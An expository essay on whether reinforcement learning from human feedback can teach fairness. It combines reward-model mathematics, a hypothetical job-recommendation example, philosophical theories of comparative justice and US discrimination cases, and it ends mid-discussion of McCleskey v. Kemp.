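# Whether fairness can be learned from judgments about individual outputs

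## How models learn from comparisons, and what fairness can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Usually, a person reads a request and two candidate answers, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and then adjust the model so its answers score higher. The method became widely known in 2022 with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as now one part of a longer process called post-training, in which models also learn by imitating chosen examples and practicing tasks whose answers a program can check.

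People might hope to teach models fairness in this way, but someone who judges outputs one at a time may not notice unfairness. Each of a lender's refusal letters may give a sound reason, even though the lender refuses one neighbourhood twice as often as another. An official may also use an indefensible method to reach a defensible decision. Whether judgments of individual outputs can still teach a model to be fair depends on how training uses them and on what "fair" means.

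### Comparisons and the reward model

A rater is a person who judges a model's outputs, or another model that stands in for such a person. A prompt is the text a model responds to, and a comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. The task is similar across projects. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters saw a query above two side-by-side reports. They had to choose the report they preferred and give their main reason in one to three sentences. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

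Training usually uses little of this detail. Lambert notes that developers often reduce a graded scale to a choice between two outputs. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Such a record doesn't include other prompts or the model's answers to other people.

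Learning from comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. People can often recognise what they want without being able to define it, so it might seem that models could learn fairness in the same way.

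Raters do not always agree with themselves, however. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, that is the agreement one would expect from raters who pick their favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It therefore makes sense to treat a choice as a matter of probability, and the standard way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model:

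P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, and the reward r(x, y) is a number representing how good output y is as a response to x. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

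The formula can also be used to calculate the exact reward difference from how often raters prefer one output to another, even when the preference is too slight to show in any single choice. If raters prefer y₁ to y₂ 55% of the time, the reward difference is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If they prefer it 80% of the time, the difference is ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39.

A reward model is trained on comparisons to give each output a single score for its prompt. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs the score. For each comparison they compute a loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and adjust the model to reduce the total loss. A chosen output that already leads by 3 contributes a loss of about 0.05, while one that trails by 3 contributes about 3.05, so the wrongly ordered pairs account for most of the adjustment.

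The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choices, as Lambert points out. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. Comparisons alone therefore do not determine whether a letter about one applicant should score higher than a letter about another.

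### From scores to a policy

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a model turns prompts into outputs. A language model is a policy in this sense, because for any prompt it gives each possible output some probability and then draws one. The last stage of RLHF changes the policy so that its outputs earn more reward. It starts from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before training on the reward, and it charges the new policy for moving away from that starting point. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the aim is to find the π that maximises

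E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the outputs the policy generates for prompts drawn from the training set. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute the divergence, one divides each output's new probability by its old probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the outputs the new policy generates.

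The penalty for moving away from the reference model grows faster than the distance moved. Suppose the only thing at issue is whether a letter recommends someone, and the reference model's letters do so half the time. The penalty for moving to 60% is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02. For moving to 90%, four times as far, it is about 0.37, some 18 times as large. The weight β multiplies this penalty, so a large β keeps the trained policy close to the reference model.

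Developers include the KL penalty because the reward model only approximates what raters want. Lambert reports that training without enough restraint can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. Most RLHF implementations still used one as of 2026.

Both terms are computed for one prompt at a time and then averaged over prompts. But a policy covers all prompts, so it has features that no single output has, such as the rate at which it recommends women. The reward model scores each output without receiving that rate as an input.

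### A thousand applicants

Suppose a model writes letters about 1,000 equally qualified job applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Each prompt contains one application, and each output is one letter that either recommends the applicant or advises against hiring them. The model recommends 300 applicants from group A (60%) and 240 from group B (48%).

Each letter reads well on its own and contains nothing false or rude. Equally qualified people still differ in the details. One may have more experience and another better exam results, so a letter can focus on a real strength or a real weakness and reach a conclusion that follows from what it mentions.

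The problem appears in the totals. If the model had recommended members of group B at group A's rate, 60 more of them would have received a recommendation. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If the model gave every applicant the same 54% probability of a recommendation, a gap at least this wide would occur about once in 7,000 attempts.

### Group, individual and procedural fairness

Group fairness compares the rates at which groups receive some outcome. The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates, here 12 percentage points, and demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. A second measure, equal error rates, takes into account what people merit. It requires that deserving people in both groups miss out equally often, and that undeserving people in both groups succeed equally often. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists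 it as equalized odds. The two requirements can conflict. If 60% of one group and 40% of another deserved a loan, a lender who made no mistakes would have equal error rates and a group gap of 20 points. Error rates were central to a well-known dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker rejected the analysis. In the applicant example, the two measures agree if all 1,000 applicants merit a recommendation. The model then wrongly passes over 40% of group A and 52% of group B, a difference of 12 points on either measure.

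Individual fairness is the requirement that people alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave it a mathematical form. The paper starts from a distance d(a, b) between any two people, near 0 when they are alike for the purpose at hand and near 1 when they are very different. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each possible outcome, and the rule is fair if the distance between M(a) and M(b) never exceeds d(a, b). Two applicants at distance 0.05 may thus differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a recommendation, and two equally qualified applicants must have the same chance. The condition applies only to chances, so a lottery that gave each of 1,000 applicants a 54% chance would satisfy it, although about 460 of them would not be recommended.

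Group parity does not guarantee individual fairness. An employer could interview the same share of each group but choose the strongest candidates from one and the weakest from the other, perhaps deliberately. Dwork and colleagues use cases like this to show that parity is insufficient. The weakness of their own definition is that somebody must supply the measure of distance between people. They regard this as one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose a measure. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that what counts as similar changes with the context, and that the definition offers no way to compare people who are not similar.

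Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached, not its result. Wang and colleagues define it for machine learning as consistency in the logic of decisions across people or groups. They measure it with feature attribution, a family of techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, and compare the estimates for similar people from two groups. They reject an earlier definition based on how many people consider a model's inputs fair, because a model may receive a sensitive fact, such as a person's sex, and still decide fairly. Suppose the applicant model had recommended 270 people from each group, making the group gap zero. The procedure would still be unfair if the model had relied on examination results for group A and on home addresses for group B, and the letters might not mention an address.

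These definitions don't settle whether fairness is a property of individual outputs or of how they compare with one another. Some philosophers hold that justice is at least partly comparative, so whether a person is treated justly depends on how others are treated. On that view, a letter cannot be judged fair by itself.

Fairness here means fairness to the people whom a model's outputs concern, such as the 1,000 applicants. Researchers also use the same vocabulary to ask whether training is fair to the raters, whose conflicting preferences a single reward model averages. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains for the worst-served group of raters. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) propose alternatives.

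### Two parts of the question

Whether a model can learn fairness from comparisons is really a pair of questions, one about the reward and one about the raters.

The reward function r(x, y) takes one application and one letter and returns one number, whereas the 12-point gap is measured across 1,000 applications and 1,000 letters. This difference does not rule out expressing fairness through a reward for single outputs. If an application reveals the applicant's group, the reward can depend on that group, and a policy that earns high reward on every letter might be fair overall.

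Raters' comparisons may not carry the information that a fair reward would need. Suppose a rater sees the file of one applicant from group B and two drafts, one recommending the applicant and a more cautious one advising against. Both drafts are accurate and well written. The rater cannot see the other 999 letters, or how the model weighed the facts in this one. Suppose raters choose the cautious draft 55% of the time for group B, but only 45% of the time for equally qualified members of group A. A reward model that fits those choices will score the cautious draft 0.20 higher than the other draft for group B and 0.20 lower for group A, even if every rater would have objected to the difference on seeing it.

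The answers can differ. A reward might be able to represent a fairness aim that no rater had the evidence to convey, in which case developers would need to show raters something else. Raters might also see an injustice clearly but have no way to record it, because the form only lets them choose between two letters about the same person.

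## The view that judging single outputs is enough

A rater who sees one letter about one applicant can see much of what might be wrong with it. The letter may insult the applicant, assume that a woman with young children will soon leave, or reject someone for a reason unrelated to the job. Those who think such judgments are enough hold that justice means giving each person their due, so a model that learns to do right by each applicant has nothing more to learn about fairness.

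### What each person is due

The *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, defined justice as the constant will to give each person his due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* calls this the most plausible candidate for a core definition. In "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that a person's due sometimes "is determined independently of that of other people" and at other times depends on the person's relations to others. If several people have a claim to a pie, the size of John's slice should depend on how many of them there are, but if someone has promised him the whole pie, he is due all of it because of the promise.

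Noncomparative justice depends only on facts about the person concerned. Feinberg wrote that a judge applying it to many people measures each in turn against an objective standard, not against one another. Once the judge has worked out what someone is due, learning how others fared cannot logically change the answer. On this account, a rater who has one applicant's file and one letter doesn't need to see the other 999 letters.

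Feinberg's main examples were undeserved punishments and rewards, grades that do not match merit, and derogatory judgments. A letter that calls an honest applicant dishonest wrongs her even if the model calls every applicant dishonest. Comparing the letters would not reveal this wrong, because the model treats every applicant the same way.

Comparing totals can also make injustice look like fairness. In *Justice versus Social Justice*, Hospers (2020) imagines ten people, five of them innocent and five guilty of crimes that carry a one-year sentence. A court that averaged their records would send all ten to prison for six months. The total time served would still be five years, but all ten would get the wrong sentence.

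Discrimination is a harder case, because the word suggests a comparison. Simons, in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, holds that discrimination is comparative. Hellman, in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, replies that a right can be noncomparative even when the reason for having it is equality. A rater doesn't need to settle their dispute to reject a letter that advises against hiring someone because she is a woman. The stated reason is bad whether or not the model wrote the same thing about anyone else.

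Some goods do not fit this account. According to Thomas Hurka's essay on individualistic and holistic desert, Samuel Scheffler holds that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. Scheffler thinks this suits criminal punishment but not the division of resources, where one person's just share depends on facts about others. Hurka thinks even desert is partly comparative. The encyclopedia's entry on justice describes a committee with more deserving candidates than honours to award. If it honours only some of them, it treats equals unequally, but if it honours nobody, everyone gets less than they deserve.

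Letters of recommendation are closer to grades than to honours, because a model can recommend everyone who merits it, even when jobs are limited. But a rater who sees only one applicant's file cannot check a letter's claim that the applicant is the best of the year.

### People, coins and rooms

Those who look for unfairness in group totals need to say which totals a fair system must equalise. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed, including demographic parity and equal error rates, and argues that almost none of them is necessary for fairness. He describes a predictor that is plainly fair and then checks which criteria it fails, because a criterion that a fair predictor can fail is not necessary for fairness.

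In his example, each person gets a random coin and is then assigned at random to room A or room B. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each person's coin will land. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the room. No other method could be expected to predict better.

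Suppose 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden lets the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the second 10 do. Each room therefore has 10 heads among 20 people, but the predictor's record differs between the rooms on ten of the eleven criteria:

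| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate (tails wrongly predicted as heads) | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate (heads wrongly predicted as tails) | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 3/4 | 3/5 |
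| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted heads (demographic parity) | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The differences arise because room A has clearer cases. A coin labelled 0.125 is easy to predict, while one labelled 0.4 is close to 50/50, so the same careful method makes twice as many mistakes in room B. Nobody in room B has been treated worse because of the room. The only criterion the example doesn't rule out is calibration within groups, which requires that, in each group, 75% of people with a score of 0.75 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Hedden defends it by arguing that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to.

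Earlier impossibility theorems showed that several of these criteria conflict when groups differ in their base rates, the rates at which their members actually reoffend, repay a loan or land heads. Hedden's rooms have equal base rates, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the failures. His argument also works without coins. He imagines a well-calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. Injustice may have shaped those people's features, but the predictor still does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

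Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, and he thinks people may use a fair prediction to make unfair decisions. He allows that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. He accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, since a fair predictor may also have to ignore group membership and features that stand in for it.

His example does not justify the letter-writing model's recommending 60% of group A and 48% of group B. The rooms differ because their occupants hold different coins, but the two groups of applicants are equally qualified. The example does show that someone who knew the two percentages but nothing about the applicants could not conclude that the model was unfair.

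### Replies to Hedden

Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, proposes a different group criterion called base rate tracking. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) defines it as requiring the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva had argued in 2022 that base rate tracking is necessary for fairness and that weak calibration is not sufficient. Weak calibration requires people with the same score to be equally likely to turn out positive whichever group they belong to, but the score need not match that likelihood. Suppose half of each group turn out positive, but a predictor gives everyone in one group 0.6 and everyone in the other 0.4. The predictor satisfies weak calibration because the groups have no score in common, but it violates base rate tracking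 because the average scores differ by 0.2 while the base rates are equal.

Hedden's predictor passes Eva's test, base rate tracking. The average score is (12 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.125)/20 = 0.5 in one room and (10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4)/20 = 0.5 in the other, and the base rate in each room is also 0.5. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, so any calibrated predictor, including Hedden's, satisfies it. They also prove that no predictor can satisfy both base rate tracking and equalised odds, except in trivial cases. Anyone who accepts base rate tracking as necessary must therefore give up equal error rates as a general requirement, much as Hedden does.

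Eva's criterion has its own critics. The encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness points out that fairness sometimes requires treating people alike even when they differ. For example, airports screen every passenger's bags, and many people would think it less fair to search only the passengers who seem riskier.

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to make the competing criteria compatible. One way is to compare error rates only between members of the two groups who have the same relevant features. In Hedden's example, nobody in room A has a coin with the same label as anybody in room B, so there would be no one to compare and the method would find no violation. It would still find one in the letter-writing model, whose applicants are equally qualified. Such a criterion might survive Hedden's argument, but applying it still requires looking at more than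 one person.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others, raises a further objection, that people are not much like coins. Hedden's predictor uses a fact about each person's own coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what a person will do from what similar people did. The paper argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. For example, a loan applicant might accept a refusal based on her own missed payments but object to one based on her neighbours'.

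Calibration has also been challenged. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should be judged the same way. The encyclopedia reports Lily Hu's point that a predictor may be calibrated for men and women and for black and white people, but not for some of the many other groups they belong to. Only a perfectly accurate predictor would be calibrated for every group.

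Other philosophers think error rates can matter to fairness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, also discussed in the encyclopedia, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Hedden's predictor would not be unfair under this principle, because nobody could improve its predictions for room B, but a real lender's model might well be if the lender had never collected good data on poorer neighbourhoods.

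None of these replies shows that a raw group gap is always unfair. But Hedden gives less support to judging single outputs than he may seem to. Both the criterion that survives his argument and Eva's criterion describe many predictions together. A single score of 0.75 cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. In the coin example, one can still check each score separately, because the correct score is printed on the coin. If every score matches its label, the scores are calibrated. Job applicants have no such labels, so a rater must be able to work out the right answer in some other way.

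### Recognising unfairness without defining it

Raters may be able to recognize unfair outputs without having a theory of fairness. Yack, reviewing Judith Shklar's *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), notes that most philosophers have defined injustice as the absence of justice and concentrated on defining justice. Shklar thought this missed a great deal. People say "this is unfair" far more often than "this is just", and she wanted to study the experience of injustice directly. Raters draw on the same kind of reaction when they compare outputs.

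John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is badly formed, even if they cannot state the rule it breaks. A review of Rawls in *The New York Review of Books* similarly describes the task of moral theory as finding general principles that explain moral beliefs people already hold. Language models learned grammar from examples, without anyone first writing down all its rules, so perhaps they can learn fairness the same way.

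Christiano and colleagues, whose raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, made the general case for learning from preferences on these grounds. They did not test their method on fairness, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose raters reject a letter that doubts a nurse's commitment because she is a mother, another that doubts an engineer's ability to learn because he is 60, and a third that doubts a salesman's honesty because of where he was born. The reward model uses the same parameters to score every letter, so each comparison also affects its scores for letters that no rater has seen. Without anyone writing a rule, it might learn to give low scores to any letter that infers a person's traits from their group, including one that doubts a wheelchair user's stamina.

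The model might instead learn something narrower, such as a list of words to avoid. Such a list would fit the three comparisons equally well, but it would miss a letter that expresses the same prejudice in polite language. More varied examples make this narrow lesson less likely, which is one reason to collect many judgments.

Collecting many verdicts also helps with careless mistakes. If each rater recognises an unfair letter 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five raters will be right about 94% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help with a prejudice they share, because they all make the same mistake.

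The comparison with grammar has a weakness too. A native speaker can tell whether a sentence is grammatical from the sentence alone, but a letter may be unfair because of something outside it. Rawls also expected people to revise some of their first judgments after weighing them against general principles, which people choosing quickly between two drafts have no chance to do.

### A group gap as a sum of decisions

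The boldest argument for judging single outputs is that group unfairness cannot exist without individual mistakes. A group's rate is just the total of the decisions about its members divided by the number of members, so if every decision is right, the group has no grounds for complaint.

To make this precise, suppose that each applicant either merits a recommendation or does not. Give each letter an error of −1 if it passes over someone who merits a recommendation, +1 if it recommends someone who does not, and 0 if it is right. Then

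group gap = (m₁ − m₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of the two groups that merit a recommendation, and e₁ and e₂ are their average errors. If all 1,000 applicants merit one, the first bracket is zero. The model passes over 200 people in group A and 260 in group B, so the average errors are −0.40 and −0.52, and their difference accounts for the entire 12-point gap. There are 460 wrong letters, and a rater who could recognise each of them could correct the gap without ever hearing of it. If instead 60% of group A and 48% of group B merited a recommendation, a model that made no mistakes would produce the same gap. Something outside the model, such as unequal schooling, might still be unjust.

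In "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen reached a similar conclusion about equality in general. He argued that the principle of treating like people alike has no content until some other value determines who is alike and how to treat them. Once that value is known, the principle is superfluous. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's thesis that statements of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements of rights. If each applicant has a right to an accurate letter and receives one, like applicants are treated alike without anyone comparing them.

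The essay *Distributive Justice* supports this step by distinguishing comparative fairness, which requires that people receive the same proportion of what they are due, from full fairness, which requires that they receive all of it. A policy that gives everyone 10% of their due is comparatively fair but still wrongs everybody. Giving everyone their full due satisfies both requirements.

In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel argues that in practice it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, and treat people of similar risk similarly, than to enforce a formal criterion for group fairness. He adds that some of these criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

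Not everyone accepts that correct decisions are always just. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, Avraham and Statman (2013) consider Adam and Eve, who have the same record and deserve the same punishment. Adam receives that punishment, but Eve receives a lighter one. On the noncomparative view, the only mistake is in Eve's sentence, and Adam has no complaint. Some writers hold this view even when officials discriminate in applying a deserved penalty. But if Adam received the full penalty because of his sex, many people would think he had been wronged.

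Even leaving that dispute aside, the decomposition argument depends on the strong premise that each case has one right answer and the rater can identify it. The argument can tolerate some rater error. If all the applicants merit a recommendation and raters wrongly prefer the negative letter 20% of the time in both groups, they treat 200 people unfairly but create no gap between the groups. A gap appears only if the mistakes are more common for one group. Whether raters avoid or notice such uneven mistakes is an empirical question.

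Identifying the right answer also requires a standard of merit. Eva raises this problem against individual fairness, which depends on a measure of how similar two people are. If a machine learning system supplies the measure, someone must first establish that the system is fair, and several equally accurate systems may disagree about which features matter. Raters face a similar difficulty when one values experience and another values exam results. And when a file would support either letter, neither counts as an error, so there are no errors to add up.

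## The view that fairness belongs to the whole pattern of decisions

Suppose an applicant from group B has excellent exam results but little experience, and the model's letter advises against hiring her. The letter is accurate, and many careful writers would have reached the same conclusion. She can complain of favouritism if the model recommends most people from group A who have the same strengths and weaknesses, but not if it writes this kind of letter about everyone with a similar file. Her own letter is word for word the same in both cases.

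On a comparative view of justice, nobody can tell from one person's letter alone whether the model treated that person fairly. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, compares this to asking whether two people are equally rich while knowing the wealth of only one. Piller also repeats a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser reportedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police beat everyone.

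### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome built a theory of claims on this idea in his essay "Fairness" (1990). A person has a claim to a good when somebody owes it to them, perhaps because of a need, a promise or a debt of gratitude. A hospital might save more lives by treating an injured surgeon first, but the lives she would later save do not strengthen her claim to treatment.

Broome's rule is that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

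person i's share = P · sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, n is the number of people with claims, and P is the number of useful parts into which the good divides. If Ann and Bryant have equal claims to some grain, each should get half. A donor heart has only one useful part, so the formula instead gives each person's chance of winning a lottery for it. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's, she should have a 2/3 chance and he a 1/3 chance.

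A lottery removes only some of the unfairness, since one person still gets the heart and the other gets nothing. Piller explains that Broome accepts that giving the heart to nobody would be perfectly fair when the claims are equal. It would still be wrong, because saving a life matters more than avoiding that unfairness. Broome agrees that people ought to satisfy claims when they can, but he does not count this as part of fairness.

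Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, argue that fairness depends on how fully claims are satisfied, as well as on whether they are satisfied in proportion, as Broome's rule requires. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. If he pays them 10 and 30, he satisfies half of each claim. If he pays them 5 and 15, he satisfies a quarter of each, which is just as fair by Broome's rule, although Romeo keeps 20 that he owes. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add a requirement to satisfy such debts as fully as possible, and give it priority when it conflicts with proportion. If all 1,000 applicants merit a recommendation, a model that recommends nobody has no group gap and obeys Broome's rule, but it violates this added requirement.

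Critics have mostly attacked the weighted lotteries. Brad Hooker, whom Piller quotes, imagines that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Hooker sees no reason to give the second person even a 1 in 1,000 chance. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't demand a lottery here, because a lottery can also cause unfairness. Giving the medicine to the person with the stronger claim denies the other any chance, but a lottery might let a much weaker claim win. Piller thinks the lottery is fairer when the claims are 51 to 49, but not when they are 90 to 10. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that a fair outcome always takes priority, so the fairness of a lottery can only break ties.

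This dispute disappears when claims are equal. Suppose an employer will accept only 540 recommendations, and all 1,000 applicants have equally strong claims to one. A lottery would give each applicant a 54% chance. The two groups would seldom receive exactly the same number of recommendations, but in about two draws out of three their recommendation rates would differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

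### Measuring claims

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can work out the chances that Broome's lotteries require. Sharadin explains their argument with the example of a medicine that Ann needs to stay alive. In one case Bryant will lose a finger without it, and in another Charles will lose an arm. Charles should have a better chance against Ann than Bryant has, but nobody seems able to calculate how much more an arm should count than a finger. Since fairness cannot require the impossible, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood conclude that it does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

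Sharadin replies that Broome's rule requires only the relative strengths of people's claims. If two people will both die without the medicine, their chances should be equal, and nobody has to put a number on the value of a life. The objection would also count against dividing grain fairly, since that too requires some idea of how strong each person's claim is. And a standard can be correct even if people cannot fully meet it. Few baseball fans know exactly how confident they are that their team will win, but this does not refute the probability rules for revising beliefs. Sharadin suggests that people who cannot measure claims exactly should look for workable approximations.

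These replies defend Broome's definition of fairness, but they don't solve the raters' practical problem. Choosing the better of two letters about Ann doesn't show whether her claim is stronger than Bryant's. Somebody would have to compare the two applicants, at least roughly. Piller points out that this is sometimes easy, as when one person has put nine hours into a shared task and the other only one.

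### When either letter is acceptable

The argument that a group gap is just a sum of individual mistakes assumes that each applicant should get one particular letter. Suppose instead that the evidence in all 1,000 files is mixed, and a competent reader would accept either a recommendation or a more cautious letter for any of them. A rater who checks each letter separately will find no mistakes, even though the model recommends 300 people from group A and 240 from group B. The entire 12-point gap comes from the model's choices between acceptable letters.

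Real files would vary more. Suppose that each group contains 150 people who clearly merit a recommendation, 100 who clearly do not, and 250 whose files could support either letter. If the model handles every clear case correctly, then

group gap = (c₁ − c₂) + (d₁q₁ − d₂q₂)

where c is the share of a group that clearly merits a recommendation, d is the share with open files, and q is the rate at which the model recommends people with open files. To reach the same totals as before, it must recommend 150 of the 250 people with open files in group A and 90 of the 250 in group B. These rates are 60% and 36%. The formula gives (0.30 − 0.30) + (0.50 × 0.60 − 0.50 × 0.36) = 0.12. The clear cases make a 24-point difference look like a 12-point one, and there still isn't a single wrong letter.

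A defender of judging single outputs could answer that if the model prefers group A because of who its members are, each such choice is made for a bad reason. That may be true, but the letter need not mention the reason. The defender could also say that each person with an open file is due a certain chance of a recommendation. But that chance is a feature of the policy, and a rater might see the same cautious letter whether the applicant's chance was 36% or 60%.

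It may also be impossible to say who lost a recommendation. The model wrote cautious letters about 160 people in group B with open files. At group A's rate, 60 of them would have received recommendations, but nothing shows which 60. On a comparative view, all 250 people in group B with open files have a complaint, including the 90 whom the model recommended, because they had a lower chance of a recommendation than similar people in group A.

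The complaint holds only if the two groups' open files are alike. If group B's open files were weaker, the gap might be harmless, as in Hedden's example, where the two rooms got different results because they held different coins.

### Two cases before the Supreme Court

American courts have had to decide whether a pattern of decisions can prove discrimination when each decision has an acceptable explanation on its own. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government accused a nationwide trucking company of keeping black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its higher-paying long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, 5% of the company's 6,472 employees were black and 4% were Spanish-surnamed. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, only 8 were black and 5 were Spanish-surnamed, and the company had hired all 8 black drivers after the litigation began. Of the company's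 white drivers, 62% drove long-distance, compared with 7% of its black and Spanish-surnamed drivers.

The company argued that statistics alone could never prove a pattern of discrimination, and that it simply hired the best-qualified applicants. The Court rejected this argument and held that assurances of good faith about individual selections could not rebut such strong evidence of systematic exclusion. Government witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents. When a black city driver in Los Angeles asked about long-distance work in 1968, his manager told him, "I don't feel that the company is ready for this right now."

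The Court treated a large and lasting imbalance between an employer's workforce and the local population as a sign of deliberate discrimination, but it did not require the two to match, and the employer could try to explain the imbalance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, also from 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a school district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. This comparison makes a court less likely to mistake a difference in qualifications for discrimination.

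Proving the pattern in *Teamsters* did not establish which workers it had harmed. The trial court found convincing evidence of harm to 30 workers and likely harm to another 4. For more than 300 others, it found no evidence either way. It gave the three groups different remedies, but an appeals court rejected that grouping and held that all of them could use their full seniority to compete for long-distance jobs.

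The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) reached a different result about the death penalty. A Georgia jury had convicted McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and recommended a death sentence. He argued that race had influenced the sentence, and relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Its raw figures showed large differences:

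| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought the death penalty | Defendants sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |

According to the Court, one of Baldus's models adjusted for 39 nonracial factors and still showed that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black people. Baldus testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most serious cases, where everyone would agree on a death sentence if there was to be a death penalty at all. The effect was strongest in the middle range, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In that range, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of cases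 with black victims. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in this range.

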